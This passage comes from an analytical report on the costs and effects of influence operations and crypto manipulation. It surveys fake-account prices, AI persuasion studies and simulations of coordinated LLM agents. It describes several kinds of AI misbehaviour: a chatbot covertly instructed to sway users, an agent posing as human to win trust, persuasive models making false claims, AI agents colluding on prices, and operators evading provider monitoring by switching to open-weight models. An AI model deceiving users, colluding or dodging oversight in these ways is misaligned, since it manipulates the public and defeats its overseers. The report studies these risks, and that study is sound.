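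This difference may explain why verification prices rose before elections on some platforms but not others. The researchers looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, while those for Facebook and Instagram showed no link to elections. The researchers suggest that influence operations raised demand for local numbers. That is plausible, but ordinary political marketers and scammers may also want more numbers at such times, and the buyers cannot be identified from prices. The increase hardly matters to buyers, since 15% on WhatsApp's average price adds about $150 to the cost of 1,000 accounts.

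A working account can also cost more than the listed price. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the gap came from the type of number, because platforms now block many of the virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk. If a buyer had to pay for failed attempts at the US average price of $0.26, 1,000 working accounts would cost about $1,240 from the first vendor and less than $290 from the second. The better numbers probably cost more than the average, since they depend on physical SIM cards.

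Even $1,240 buys only a thousand empty profiles. Many operations let accounts age and post harmlessly before using them, and someone has to run them during that time. If setting up a believable profile took an hour of work at $5 an hour, 1,000 profiles would cost $5,000 in labour, about 19 times the average price of 1,000 US verifications. Gaining followers takes more time or money.

An operation must also replace the accounts that platforms remove. To keep 1,000 accounts live all year when each lasts a week, it must register about 52,000. Verification alone would cost about $13,500 at the average US price. If each replacement also took an hour of work, the labour would cost $260,000, so an operation that loses accounts this quickly can hardly afford to make them convincing.

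Fake engagement is cheap too. A 2022 study that Dek co-wrote found that about ten euros (slightly more than $10) bought some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post, so a fake comment cost about five cents. At that rate, the Social Design Agency's monthly target of 60,000 comments in France and Germany would have cost about $3,000. Off-the-shelf comments would not have followed the agency's political line or responded to what people had said, which is presumably why it planned to produce its own. Bought views can make a post look popular or a contractor's report look good, but they do not mean that anyone read the post.

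### How far operations spread

Investigators often compare operations using the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It rates an operation by how far its messages travelled from where the operators first posted them.

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The messages stayed in one community on one platform. |
| 2 | They reached several communities on one platform, or appeared on several platforms without spreading on any of them. |
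| 3 | They reached several communities on several platforms. |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeated them uncritically. |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplified them. |
| 6 | They led to a policy response or other concrete action, or included a call for violence. |

By these definitions, the visible part of the campaign against Takaichi belongs in Category 2, because it used several platforms but did not spread on any of them. OpenAI placed Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, at the top of Category 3. Its posts spread widely on social media, but OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet pick them up. Rybar's documents include proposals for campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign in Africa that the campaigns had gone ahead.

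The scale is useful because outsiders can apply it without access to a platform's private data. But it does not count the people an operation reached, and one lucky post can decide the rating. If the Social Design Agency did make the meme that Musk shared, that image alone puts its operation in Category 5.

Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, used Meta's data on 49 networks that the company had caught posing as other people. Thirteen had political aims and 36 were after money. Between June 2020 and February 2021, the networks reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, about 15% of its active adult users in the US.

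Three of the networks accounted for nearly 80% of those people, while eight reached fewer than 1,000 each. The largest belonged to Rally Forge, a US marketing firm that worked for the conservative nonprofit Turning Point USA. Its accounts reached 1.3 million people directly, and another 12 million saw its posts only because users outside the network had reshared them. A group from Kosovo reached about ten million people with one hijacked comedy page and six fake accounts. Judged by its activity on Facebook alone, the Kosovo network would rate no higher than Category 2.

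Two networks tied to the Internet Research Agency reached far fewer Facebook users, roughly 15,500 and 1,800. Evidently, neither a well-funded sponsor nor the number of accounts predicted a network's reach in 2020. The most successful networks all posted material that strangers wanted to share. Advertising played little part, since the networks paid to promote only 0.6% of their posts.

These results cover only networks that Meta detected, and undetected operations might have grown differently. Even among survey participants who encountered the networks in the weeks before the election, the networks' posts made up an average of only 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook.

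### From reach to changed opinions

The Internet Research Agency got views very cheaply in 2016. Twitter counted 288 million views of the agency's posts between September 1 and November 15. Project Lakhta's budget was $1.25 million a month, or about $3.1 million for those two and a half months. Even if all of it had gone to Twitter, each view would have cost about one cent, which is roughly a hundred times the price of a fake view.

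Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied the effect of those views. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, and afterwards obtained a record of how they had voted. They also collected the posts that had appeared in each person's feed. This let them test whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their opinions more between the two surveys.

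About 63% of the respondents had at least one such post in their feed, which suggests that about 32 million Americans did. But 1% of respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, and most of those Republicans presumably already favoured Donald Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

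Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their ideology or their perception of how far apart the candidates were. They also found no meaningful relationship between exposure and votes. Their best estimate is that the posts lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

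The upper end of that interval, 0.78 points, applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults, so it is not directly comparable to Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. If the posts moved nobody else, a shift of that size would have taken fewer than 0.2% of all adults from Hillary Clinton to Trump and changed the margin by about 0.3 points. On this evidence, the tweets are unlikely to have decided the election.

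It does not show that they had no effect. For almost all the outcomes on issues and polarization, Eady and colleagues could rule out only relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations. In experiments they cite, targeted issue advertisements moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as that of ordinary political advertising.

The design has other limits. Exposure to the posts was not random, so people with many of them in their feeds may have differed from others in ways that also affected their votes. People did not necessarily read the posts in their feeds. The estimates also depend heavily on the handful of people who received most of the posts. A campaign that reached undecided voters might have produced a different result. The study leaves out Facebook, Instagram, and the hacking and leaking of documents. It also cannot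 measure the effect of the scandal that followed, which may have damaged trust in elections more than the posts did.

Later data have not settled the matter. Appel and colleagues examined two of the profit-seeking networks from 2020 and found that people who had seen the networks' posts were worse at telling true claims from false ones. Most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's characteristics before they saw the posts. The researchers warn against treating either result as causal.

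This uncertainty makes it almost impossible to say how much it costs to change one person's opinion. Suppose the Russian tweets won over one in every thousand of the 32 million people who had them in their feeds. That would be 32,000 votes, and even if Project Lakhta had spent its entire $12 million for 2016 on Twitter, each would have cost $375. Eady and colleagues' results are compatible with that outcome, but also with the tweets having won over nobody.

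## Persuasion: what AI makes cheaper and what it makes more effective

Discussions of AI propaganda often merge three claims: that AI makes messages cheaper to write, which lowers the cost (*C*) in the first section's accounting rule; that it persuades better in each conversation, which raises the share of people who act (*a*); and that it gets more people to listen, which raises the number reached (*N*). There is good evidence for the first two claims, but much less for the third.

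### What a usable post costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when a language model would save a propagandist money. Few people at the time expected operators to let models post unsupervised, so in Musser's main model a person reviews every draft:

**Cost per usable post = (w / (α × q) + m) / u**

Here *w* is the worker's hourly wage and *q* is the number of posts the worker can write in an hour. Reviewing a draft is *α* times faster than writing a post, generating a draft costs *m*, and *u* is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit. Without a model, a post costs *w*/*q*.

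In the middle of Musser's ranges, a worker earns $5.47 and writes 15 posts per hour, so each post costs about 36 cents. Reviewing a draft is six times faster than writing a post, so it costs about 6 cents, and the model adds 1 cent per draft. If three in four drafts are usable, a usable post costs 9.4 cents, or 74% less than one the worker writes. The model saves money in this example as long as more than 19% of its drafts are usable.

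Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values instead of relying on the midpoints. On average, a model broke even when 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range from 12% to 51%. A highly reliable model cut the cost of content by up to about 70%. For a campaign of ten million posts with 75% usable drafts, the expected saving was $3 million, with a range from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

These ranges are wide because the inputs are rough. Wages and quotas come from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, which paid $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts an hour. The review speed comes from studies of programmers who used AI to complete code, and checking a line of code may be very different from checking a political comment. The review speed accounts for most of the uncertainty about the break-even point.

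Models have become cheaper and more reliable since 2023, but this changes the example less than one might expect.

| How the campaign produces posts | Cost per usable post | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes every post | 36.5 cents | None |
| A person reviews drafts that cost 1 cent, 75% usable | 9.4 cents | 74% |
| A person reviews free drafts, 75% usable | 8.1 cents | 78% |
| A person reviews free drafts, all usable | 6.1 cents | 83% |
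| Nobody reviews drafts that cost 1 cent, all usable | 1 cent | 97% |

In this example, the saving cannot exceed 83% while a person reads every draft, because the reading costs 6 cents no matter what models cost in 2026. Better models matter mainly if they are good enough that operators stop checking the drafts.

Model prices matter more for an agent that reads before it writes. Musser assumed a post of about 40 tokens, the short pieces of text that companies charge by. At the GPT-4 price of $0.00006 per token that Musser used, an agent that processed 5,000 tokens of a discussion before replying would have cost about 30 cents per reply, almost as much as paying a person to write it. At a tenth of that price, it would cost 3 cents. Falling prices therefore save little on isolated posts but could make long conversations affordable.

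These savings apply only to writing. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the content. Some sponsors may not want the savings, since a department that gains status from its headcount has little reason to cut staff.

### Why monitoring deters little

A company that runs its own model can look for propagandists among its users and close their accounts. Musser assumed that regaining access would take a worker half an hour to two hours, at an average cost of about $7. If the company catches one draft in a thousand, the expected penalty is 0.7 cents per draft. If it catches one in ten, the penalty is about 70 cents, far more than the cost of writing a post by hand. Detection that good would remove the incentive to use the model. But in a summary for CSET, a Georgetown University research center, Musser called it extremely hard to achieve.

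Open-weight models also limit how much monitoring can cost a propagandist. If an open-weight model produces nine usable drafts for every ten from the monitored one, an operator who switches has to generate and review about 11% more drafts. In the example above, that adds about 0.8 cents for each draft the monitored model would have produced. Once the expected penalty per draft exceeds that amount, the operator switches, and stricter monitoring has no further effect. Averaging over all the ranges, Musser put the switching point at roughly two detections per thousand drafts. Monitoring would then add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

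Musser assumed that adapting an open-weight model to the task would cost $600. If the monitored model is equally reliable and the company running it catches one draft in a thousand, switching to the adapted model is cheaper for campaigns of more than about 130,000 posts. Training a model from scratch, at $4.6 million, would save money only for campaigns of more than about 410 million posts.

Propagandists do not always choose the cheapest option. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, which suggests that their operators used a monitored model and did not read its output. Convenience may keep some operators on monitored models even when an alternative would cost less.

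### What a conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, was the largest study of AI persuasion up to that time. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An effect of ten points means that average agreement rose by ten points compared with a control group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

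A conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Of eight strategies, offering plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much public concern has focused on personalized propaganda.

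Hackenburg and colleagues tested a method that bears directly on a campaign's costs. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best, and sent only that reply. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about six points to nine, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. But copying the method would add costs, because the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations with measured changes of opinion. Influence operations rarely get such feedback.

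The most persuasive systems were often less accurate. A 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of the push for persuasion, because telling a model to fabricate evidence did not make it more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments. In total, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. Most groups of human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best won prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance.

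| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

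AI's lead appears to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to the length and pace of human replies, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across humans and AI, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true.

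This matters for covert campaigns because an account posing as an ordinary person can't plausibly send 300 words in a second. Participants also rated the slowed-down AI as more human. An agent that kept to a human pace would lose about four points of its effect but still be about twice as persuasive as the survey workers. Those workers are probably more like the staff of an office such as the Internet Research Agency than champion debaters are.

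An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found that chatbots moved opinions only about as much as videos of human advocates or ordinary campaign advertisements. The researchers had told the chatbots to listen, show compassion and build rapport. A typical chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, about as many as the AI in the 2026 experiments wrote in a single reply. Older models and a different comparison may explain part of the difference from the 2026 results, but the chatbots probably also persuaded less because they gave so little information.

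The effects also fade. Five to ten months after the 2026 experiments, AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. An influence operation that wants to affect a vote months later would need to keep talking to people, which costs more. Fading matters less to someone selling a coin, because the buyer has already paid.

### From agreement to money

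People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade them to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to the charity. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The stakes were low, since participants were giving away a small sum they had just received.

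Romance-baiting involves much larger sums. Scammers befriend or court strangers online, then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. The victim deals with one supposed friend, so this is usually plain fraud rather than a coordinated manipulation campaign, but it shows how much money long conversations can earn and how much labour they take. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had been trafficked into scam compounds in Southeast Asia.

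In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff contacted targets and built trust, mostly through scripted text messages. The other 13% handled management, money laundering, technology and the final request for money. From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all reported daily use of ChatGPT. The workers mainly used it to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies.

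The 87% figure is a share of staff, not of costs. Insiders said the main barrier to further automation was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model. An operation that pays normal wages would gain more from automation, and so might one that fears a police raid on its offices.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could build trust itself. For a week, 22 volunteers each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the agent more.

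This is weak evidence that AI makes a better scammer. The sample was tiny, and the human partners had only six hours of training. The agent recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, so the apps may explain some of the difference. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings. The experiment does show that an agent could keep up a false identity for a week with people who had no reason to expect one.

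### Getting people to talk

Participants in these experiments had all agreed to hold a conversation, usually for pay. The results show what happens once someone is talking to an AI, but not how many targets would answer a stranger or keep going, which Hackenburg and colleagues called a critical bottleneck in their 2025 paper. Their participants could collect the full fee after two exchanges but stayed for an average of seven, so many did find the discussion interesting, though they were people who had already signed up for a study.

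Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured the effect of covert persuasion by a chatbot. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom chatbot as an everyday assistant. After four weeks, they switched some participants, without their knowledge, to a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others kept the ordinary version for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

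That one conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. On a broader scale of three questions, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations for the conversation and 0.034 for the covert argument.

The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to argue its position. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert chatbot's users still never encountered it. Even among people who heard the argument because of the chatbot's secret instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words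 per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

A more forceful chatbot might have persuaded more people, but it would also have been easier to notice. Users found even the restrained version more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues paid people to hold at least ten conversations with this chatbot every week, whereas most covert campaigns have to get unpaid strangers to reply. An openly labelled AI assistant that supported the liberal candidate in Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election gives some idea of how many do. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the assistant's sponsors said they had texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and received just over 10,000 responses, or about 0.9%.

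If every response had led to a conversation as effective as the 21-point one about basic income, the campaign would have changed the votes of about 2,100 people, or 0.2% of those texted. The true number was probably much lower, since some responses may have been requests to stop and a choice of candidate may be harder to change than a view on basic income. A message that appeared to come from a person might have drawn more replies, but the Wisconsin figures cannot show how many more.

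A Republican strategist quoted in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) said that humans write and send the first campaign text in almost all cases, and that AI is used once the recipient replies. Used this way, AI improves the campaign's replies but does not help it get the first response.

Audience size can easily matter more than the quality of the argument. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, a 2025 essay by Ben Tappin, argues this about digital content in general. Among the networks that Meta removed around the 2020 election, the largest reached thousands of times as many people as the smallest. Making the small ones three times as persuasive would have done little to make up for that difference.

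Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people into a conversation, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. That saving is far smaller than the saving on writing. Ordinary methods were also much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more advertising more easily than it can find more people who want to talk to a chatbot. The estimate used models from 2024 and early 2025, so more persuasive models may have lowered the cost since then.

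Long, personal contact might overcome the problem. Romance scammers also begin with strangers, often with a text that seems to have gone to a wrong number, and enough people answer to support a large industry. The scammers drop targets who have little money or reply rarely, because each conversation takes up a worker's time. If agents made conversation cheaper, scammers could keep talking to more of these people.

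Whether this pays depends on *v*, the value of a success. Suppose that months of conversation cost $50 per target. A scam that takes $50,000 from each victim would break even if it succeeded with one target in a thousand. A pump group whose recruits are worth one dollar each, as in Dhawan and Putniņš's example, would lose money even if every target bought. An influence operation would pay $50 per changed opinion even if it persuaded every target, which is no better than Chen and colleagues' estimate for short conversations. Long personal contact therefore suits fraud better than mass politics, although a government might pay for it to influence a few important people.

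It is also uncertain how well agents would hold people's attention. Familiarity alone had little effect in Velez and colleagues' experiment. People who already trusted the chatbot moved somewhat more than those who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Using a chatbot for errands is different from having a friendship with it, however, and the volunteers in the WhatsApp study seemed to enjoy the agent's company, sending it 70% to 80% of all their messages. But they had instructions to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the study could not measure how many targets would have dropped out in the first few days. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers were starting to automate first contact, but none described a scam in which AI handled the whole relationship.

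## Coordination: what agents can take over from human organizers

Someone or something has to decide which account speaks, when, and in response to what, however well the agents argue. The Internet Research Agency used managers, analysts and two shifts a day to do this. Some of that work existed only because the agency employed people, and it would disappear if agents replaced them. The remaining work consists of six tasks.

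| Task | What ordinary scripts could already do | What language models add | What depends on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning roles | Give each account a fixed job, such as posting or re-sharing | Work out a division of labour from a general goal | Little, if one operator owns every account |
| Keeping personas consistent | Store a name, a photo and stock phrases | Remember past conversations and reply in character | Targets must trust the persona |
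| Timing | Almost everything | Very little | Readers or buyers must be online |
| Reacting to events | Follow preset triggers, such as a price or a keyword | Interpret news, objections and jokes | Little |
| Measuring results | Count views, replies and trades | Summarize what people wrote | There must be genuine responses to measure |
| Keeping members loyal | Count invitations and hand out ranks | Answer each member's questions and complaints | Members want profits, wages or a cause |

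Language models help most with personas and reacting, which scripts handled clumsily, and least with timing. An operator doesn't have to keep its own agents loyal with wages or early notice of which coin to buy. It still has to keep the loyalty of any human followers, whose money or attention the operator wants.

### The argument about AI swarms

The best-known case that agents will transform this work is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. It contrasts swarms with older campaigns, which relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. Its conclusion that swarms could shift public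 opinion rests on four premises, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

First, agents can maintain an identity over time, though the direct evidence for this is small-scale. In the WhatsApp experiment from the previous section, an agent passed as human for a week with 22 volunteers. The experiment did not test whether thousands of such personas could last for months among people who tell each other what they notice.

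The second premise is that agents can coordinate by themselves. Schroeder and colleagues imagine one operator running thousands of personas that adapt locally and occasionally synchronize with a central program. The evidence for this premise comes from simulations, including the one described below.

Third, agents are supposed to learn from feedback. Schroeder and colleagues write that, "with sufficient signals", swarms may run millions of small experiments on their messages and spread the winning versions. Those experiments would need a very large number of views. Suppose 1% of viewers share a post and a better wording would raise this to 1.2%. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), an operator would need about 43,000 views of each version. A million such tests would take about 85 billion views. The most popular Pixiv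 meme that OpenAI found in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi had 108 views. Fast experimentation would therefore help campaigns that already have a large audience much more than those still looking for one. Shares are also a poor guide to changed opinions, so a swarm might learn to get more shares without changing more minds.

The final premise is that apparent agreement changes what people believe. A swarm would plant the same view in many separate communities and like its own posts, creating what Schroeder and colleagues call a synthetic consensus. People would then follow what their peers seem to think. People plausibly do this to some extent, but the passage making the claim cites no experiment in which a crowd of AI accounts changed real people's opinions. Schroeder and colleagues also say the harms depend on how platforms rank, moderate and earn money from posts.

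Schroeder and colleagues also use the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign to show how speed and budgets limit human operators. But faster operators might not have reached anyone beyond the few, mostly sympathetic people who saw most of the agency's posts. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to overcome this by mapping social networks, finding receptive communities and winning followers there. If agents can do that cheaply, reaching an audience will be less of a constraint, and the argument will be much stronger.

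Two of the harms in the article do not depend on persuading the public. A swarm could harass a journalist or dissident until that person withdraws from public life. It could also fill the web with articles meant to be collected as training data for language models. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Russian "Pravda" network, which publishes the same articles on hundreds of sites that few humans visit. Cheaper coordination is worth more in these cases because neither requires a large human audience.

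### An influence operation with simulated users

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested the second premise on a simulated version of X. Ten agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. Another 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the 40 leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it. All 50 agents ran on the same open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B.

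The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates. In the third, they met every five rounds, reviewed their results and proposed strategies, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a plan. Each condition ran three times for 50 rounds.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Group planning |
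|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to one another's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what campaign agents re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average number of posts in a chain started by the campaign | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

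Orlando and colleagues emphasize that knowing one's teammates worked almost as well as planning together. The first column seems at least as important, because it suggests that a common goal produced most of the coordination. Nine of the 49 other accounts belonged to the campaign, so an agent that re-shared at random would have picked a teammate about 18% of the time. Without knowing who their teammates were, agents picked one 82% of the time, presumably because they were all looking for posts that supported the same candidate.

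The effect of knowing teammates is also hard to interpret. The main text says the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but the appendix says the prompt that named the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the increase may therefore come from agents following those instructions. Once an operator has a list of friendly accounts, an ordinary script can also re-share their posts.

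The agents' plans were more impressive than their measured effect. The agents recommended tactics that a human campaign manager would recognize: boosting posts that had done well, keeping to shared phrases, replying to receptive outsiders and pairing a frequent poster with a more engaging one. These recommendations suggest that agents can assign roles and review results without detailed orders, which would save managers' time.

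The simulation provides much less evidence about the effect on an audience. The ordinary users were language models whose prompt placed them in an online discussion of the topic. Half of their recommended posts came at random from accounts they did not follow, so the campaign could reach them without first winning them as followers. The campaign also controlled a fifth of all accounts, whereas Russian posts made up a very small share of the feeds that Eady and colleagues studied. More than 80% of the sympathetic simulated users adopted the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer campaign posts. Real people have other things to read, and nobody knows whether they would behave similarly. The study measured hashtags and re-shares, and Orlando and colleagues note that using a hashtag need not mean agreeing with it.

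Even within the simulation, better coordination did not bring in a more varied audience. The small differences are also less certain than the reported significance tests suggest, because some tests treat every pair of posts or agents as a separate observation, although each condition was run only three times.

### Fake trading was already automated

Simple code was already handling much of the coordination in market manipulation years before ChatGPT appeared. It mainly carried out wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to make an asset look popular.

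To catch firms that sold this service, the FBI created its own cryptocurrency, NexFundAI, and a company to go with it. In October 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced charges against 18 people and companies in *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud*. Authorities seized more than $25 million in cryptocurrency and shut down bots that had made fake trades in about 60 coins.

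The charging documents show that people did little of the routine work. An employee of one firm, CLS Global, told a supposed client that its algorithm "basically does self-trades, buying and selling". Employees of another, ZM Quant, described trading ten or twenty times a minute. Clients of a third, MyTrade, could use a dashboard to choose how much fake volume they wanted each day. The founder of a fourth firm, Gotbit, allegedly kept spreadsheets comparing "Created Volume" with "Market Volume", a simple way to separate the firm's own activity from genuine engagement.

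Gotbit's founder described his wash-trading code in a 2019 interview. The firm charged monthly fees, according to Investment Executive, and took in tens of millions of dollars from clients between 2018 and 2024. It later admitted manipulating the price and volume of clients' tokens. A court sentenced the founder to eight months in prison in June 2025 and ordered the firm to forfeit about $23 million and shut down, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “Gotbit” and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation*.

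Clients paid for fake trading volume because it could get a coin onto CoinMarketCap, a site that lists trending cryptocurrencies, or onto a larger exchange, where real buyers would see it. A language model would add little to the trading itself, but it could do more of the surrounding work, such as finding clients or writing false claims about a coin. It might also have done some of the work of the leaders of Saitama, a token once valued at $7.5 billion. In 2021 they allegedly used Telegram to arrange many small purchases among themselves so that outsiders would think new buyers were arriving.

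No bot could supply the other buyers the scheme needed. MyTrade's founder, who agreed to plead guilty, told the supposed client that the aim was to find those buyers and "make [the other buyers] lose money in order to make profit".

### Can agents replace the members of a pump group?

Suppose an organizer replaces all the members of a pump group with agents. The agents can post excited messages, claim to have made money and buy within a second of the signal. Unlike members of Big Pump Signal, they will never sell before the organizer does.

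In Dhawan and Putniņš's model from the first section, an organizer who already holds ten coins gains $1 from each recruit who buys a coin. Ten recruits therefore bring the organizer $10, which is the total they lose.

If ten agents buy with the organizer's money, the organizer's original coins still gain $10, but the agents' coins lose $10. The organizer owns both, so the gain and loss cancel, and the exchange's fees on every trade leave the organizer with a net loss. Using more agents or cleverer ones doesn't change this, because as long as no outsider buys, the price falls back along the same path it rose.

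The agents become useful once some real buyers appear. If the agents buy their ten coins first, the organizer effectively holds 20 coins, and each later recruit is worth two dollars instead of one, so five real buyers bring in as much as ten did before. The organizer could get the same return by buying all 20 coins personally, with the same risk of being stuck with them if nobody comes, so the agents add only the appearance of a crowd.

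An influence operation can get further without real members than a pump-and-dump group can, because the group has to end up with other people's money. A fake crowd may be enough to intimidate one critic, and a sponsor may pay for posts that nobody reads.

### When the agents have different owners

Agents owned by one organizer have no reason to cheat one another. Research on collusion usually studies a harder problem, in which agents working for competing firms keep prices high or otherwise restrain competition. That research is relevant to manipulation campaigns if several organizers, each with their own agents, want to move the same price.

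Language models do sometimes try to collude. In February 2026 the company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents while running a simulated vending-machine business, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). But collusion may not increase profits if too few buyers accept the higher prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five AI sellers traded with five AI buyers for 30 rounds. Sellers who could message each other coordinated more and asked for higher prices. Yet their average total profit was $451, compared with $613 for sellers who could not communicate, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

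Collusion is also harder for larger groups of agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers reached stable collusion after an average of 195 rounds and four sellers after 542. Five sellers did not reach it within 1,000 rounds in any of ten runs. These agents could coordinate only through their prices, so the result does not apply to organizers who can talk on Telegram.

An agreement among rivals also needs some way to punish cheats. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for such punishment by copying a simulated market partway through, forcing one agent in the copy to cheat, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two versions. They counted a cartel as real if the rival retaliated enough to make cheating unprofitable. Of nine language models that set prices without special training, only one punished cheating. Most models that wrote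 about price wars never started one. High prices often came from crude habits unrelated to the rival, such as fixing on a particular number. Tran and Yu could train small models to retaliate, but only in some runs and mostly against large price cuts. An organizer who relied on other people's agents to hold a coin until an agreed time would take a considerable risk.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, found few studies of agents trading with one another in live markets.

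### Late buyers that are also machines

Agents can supply the missing money in one way, by spending someone else's. A person who lets an agent trade for them can become a late buyer without reading a message from the pump group.

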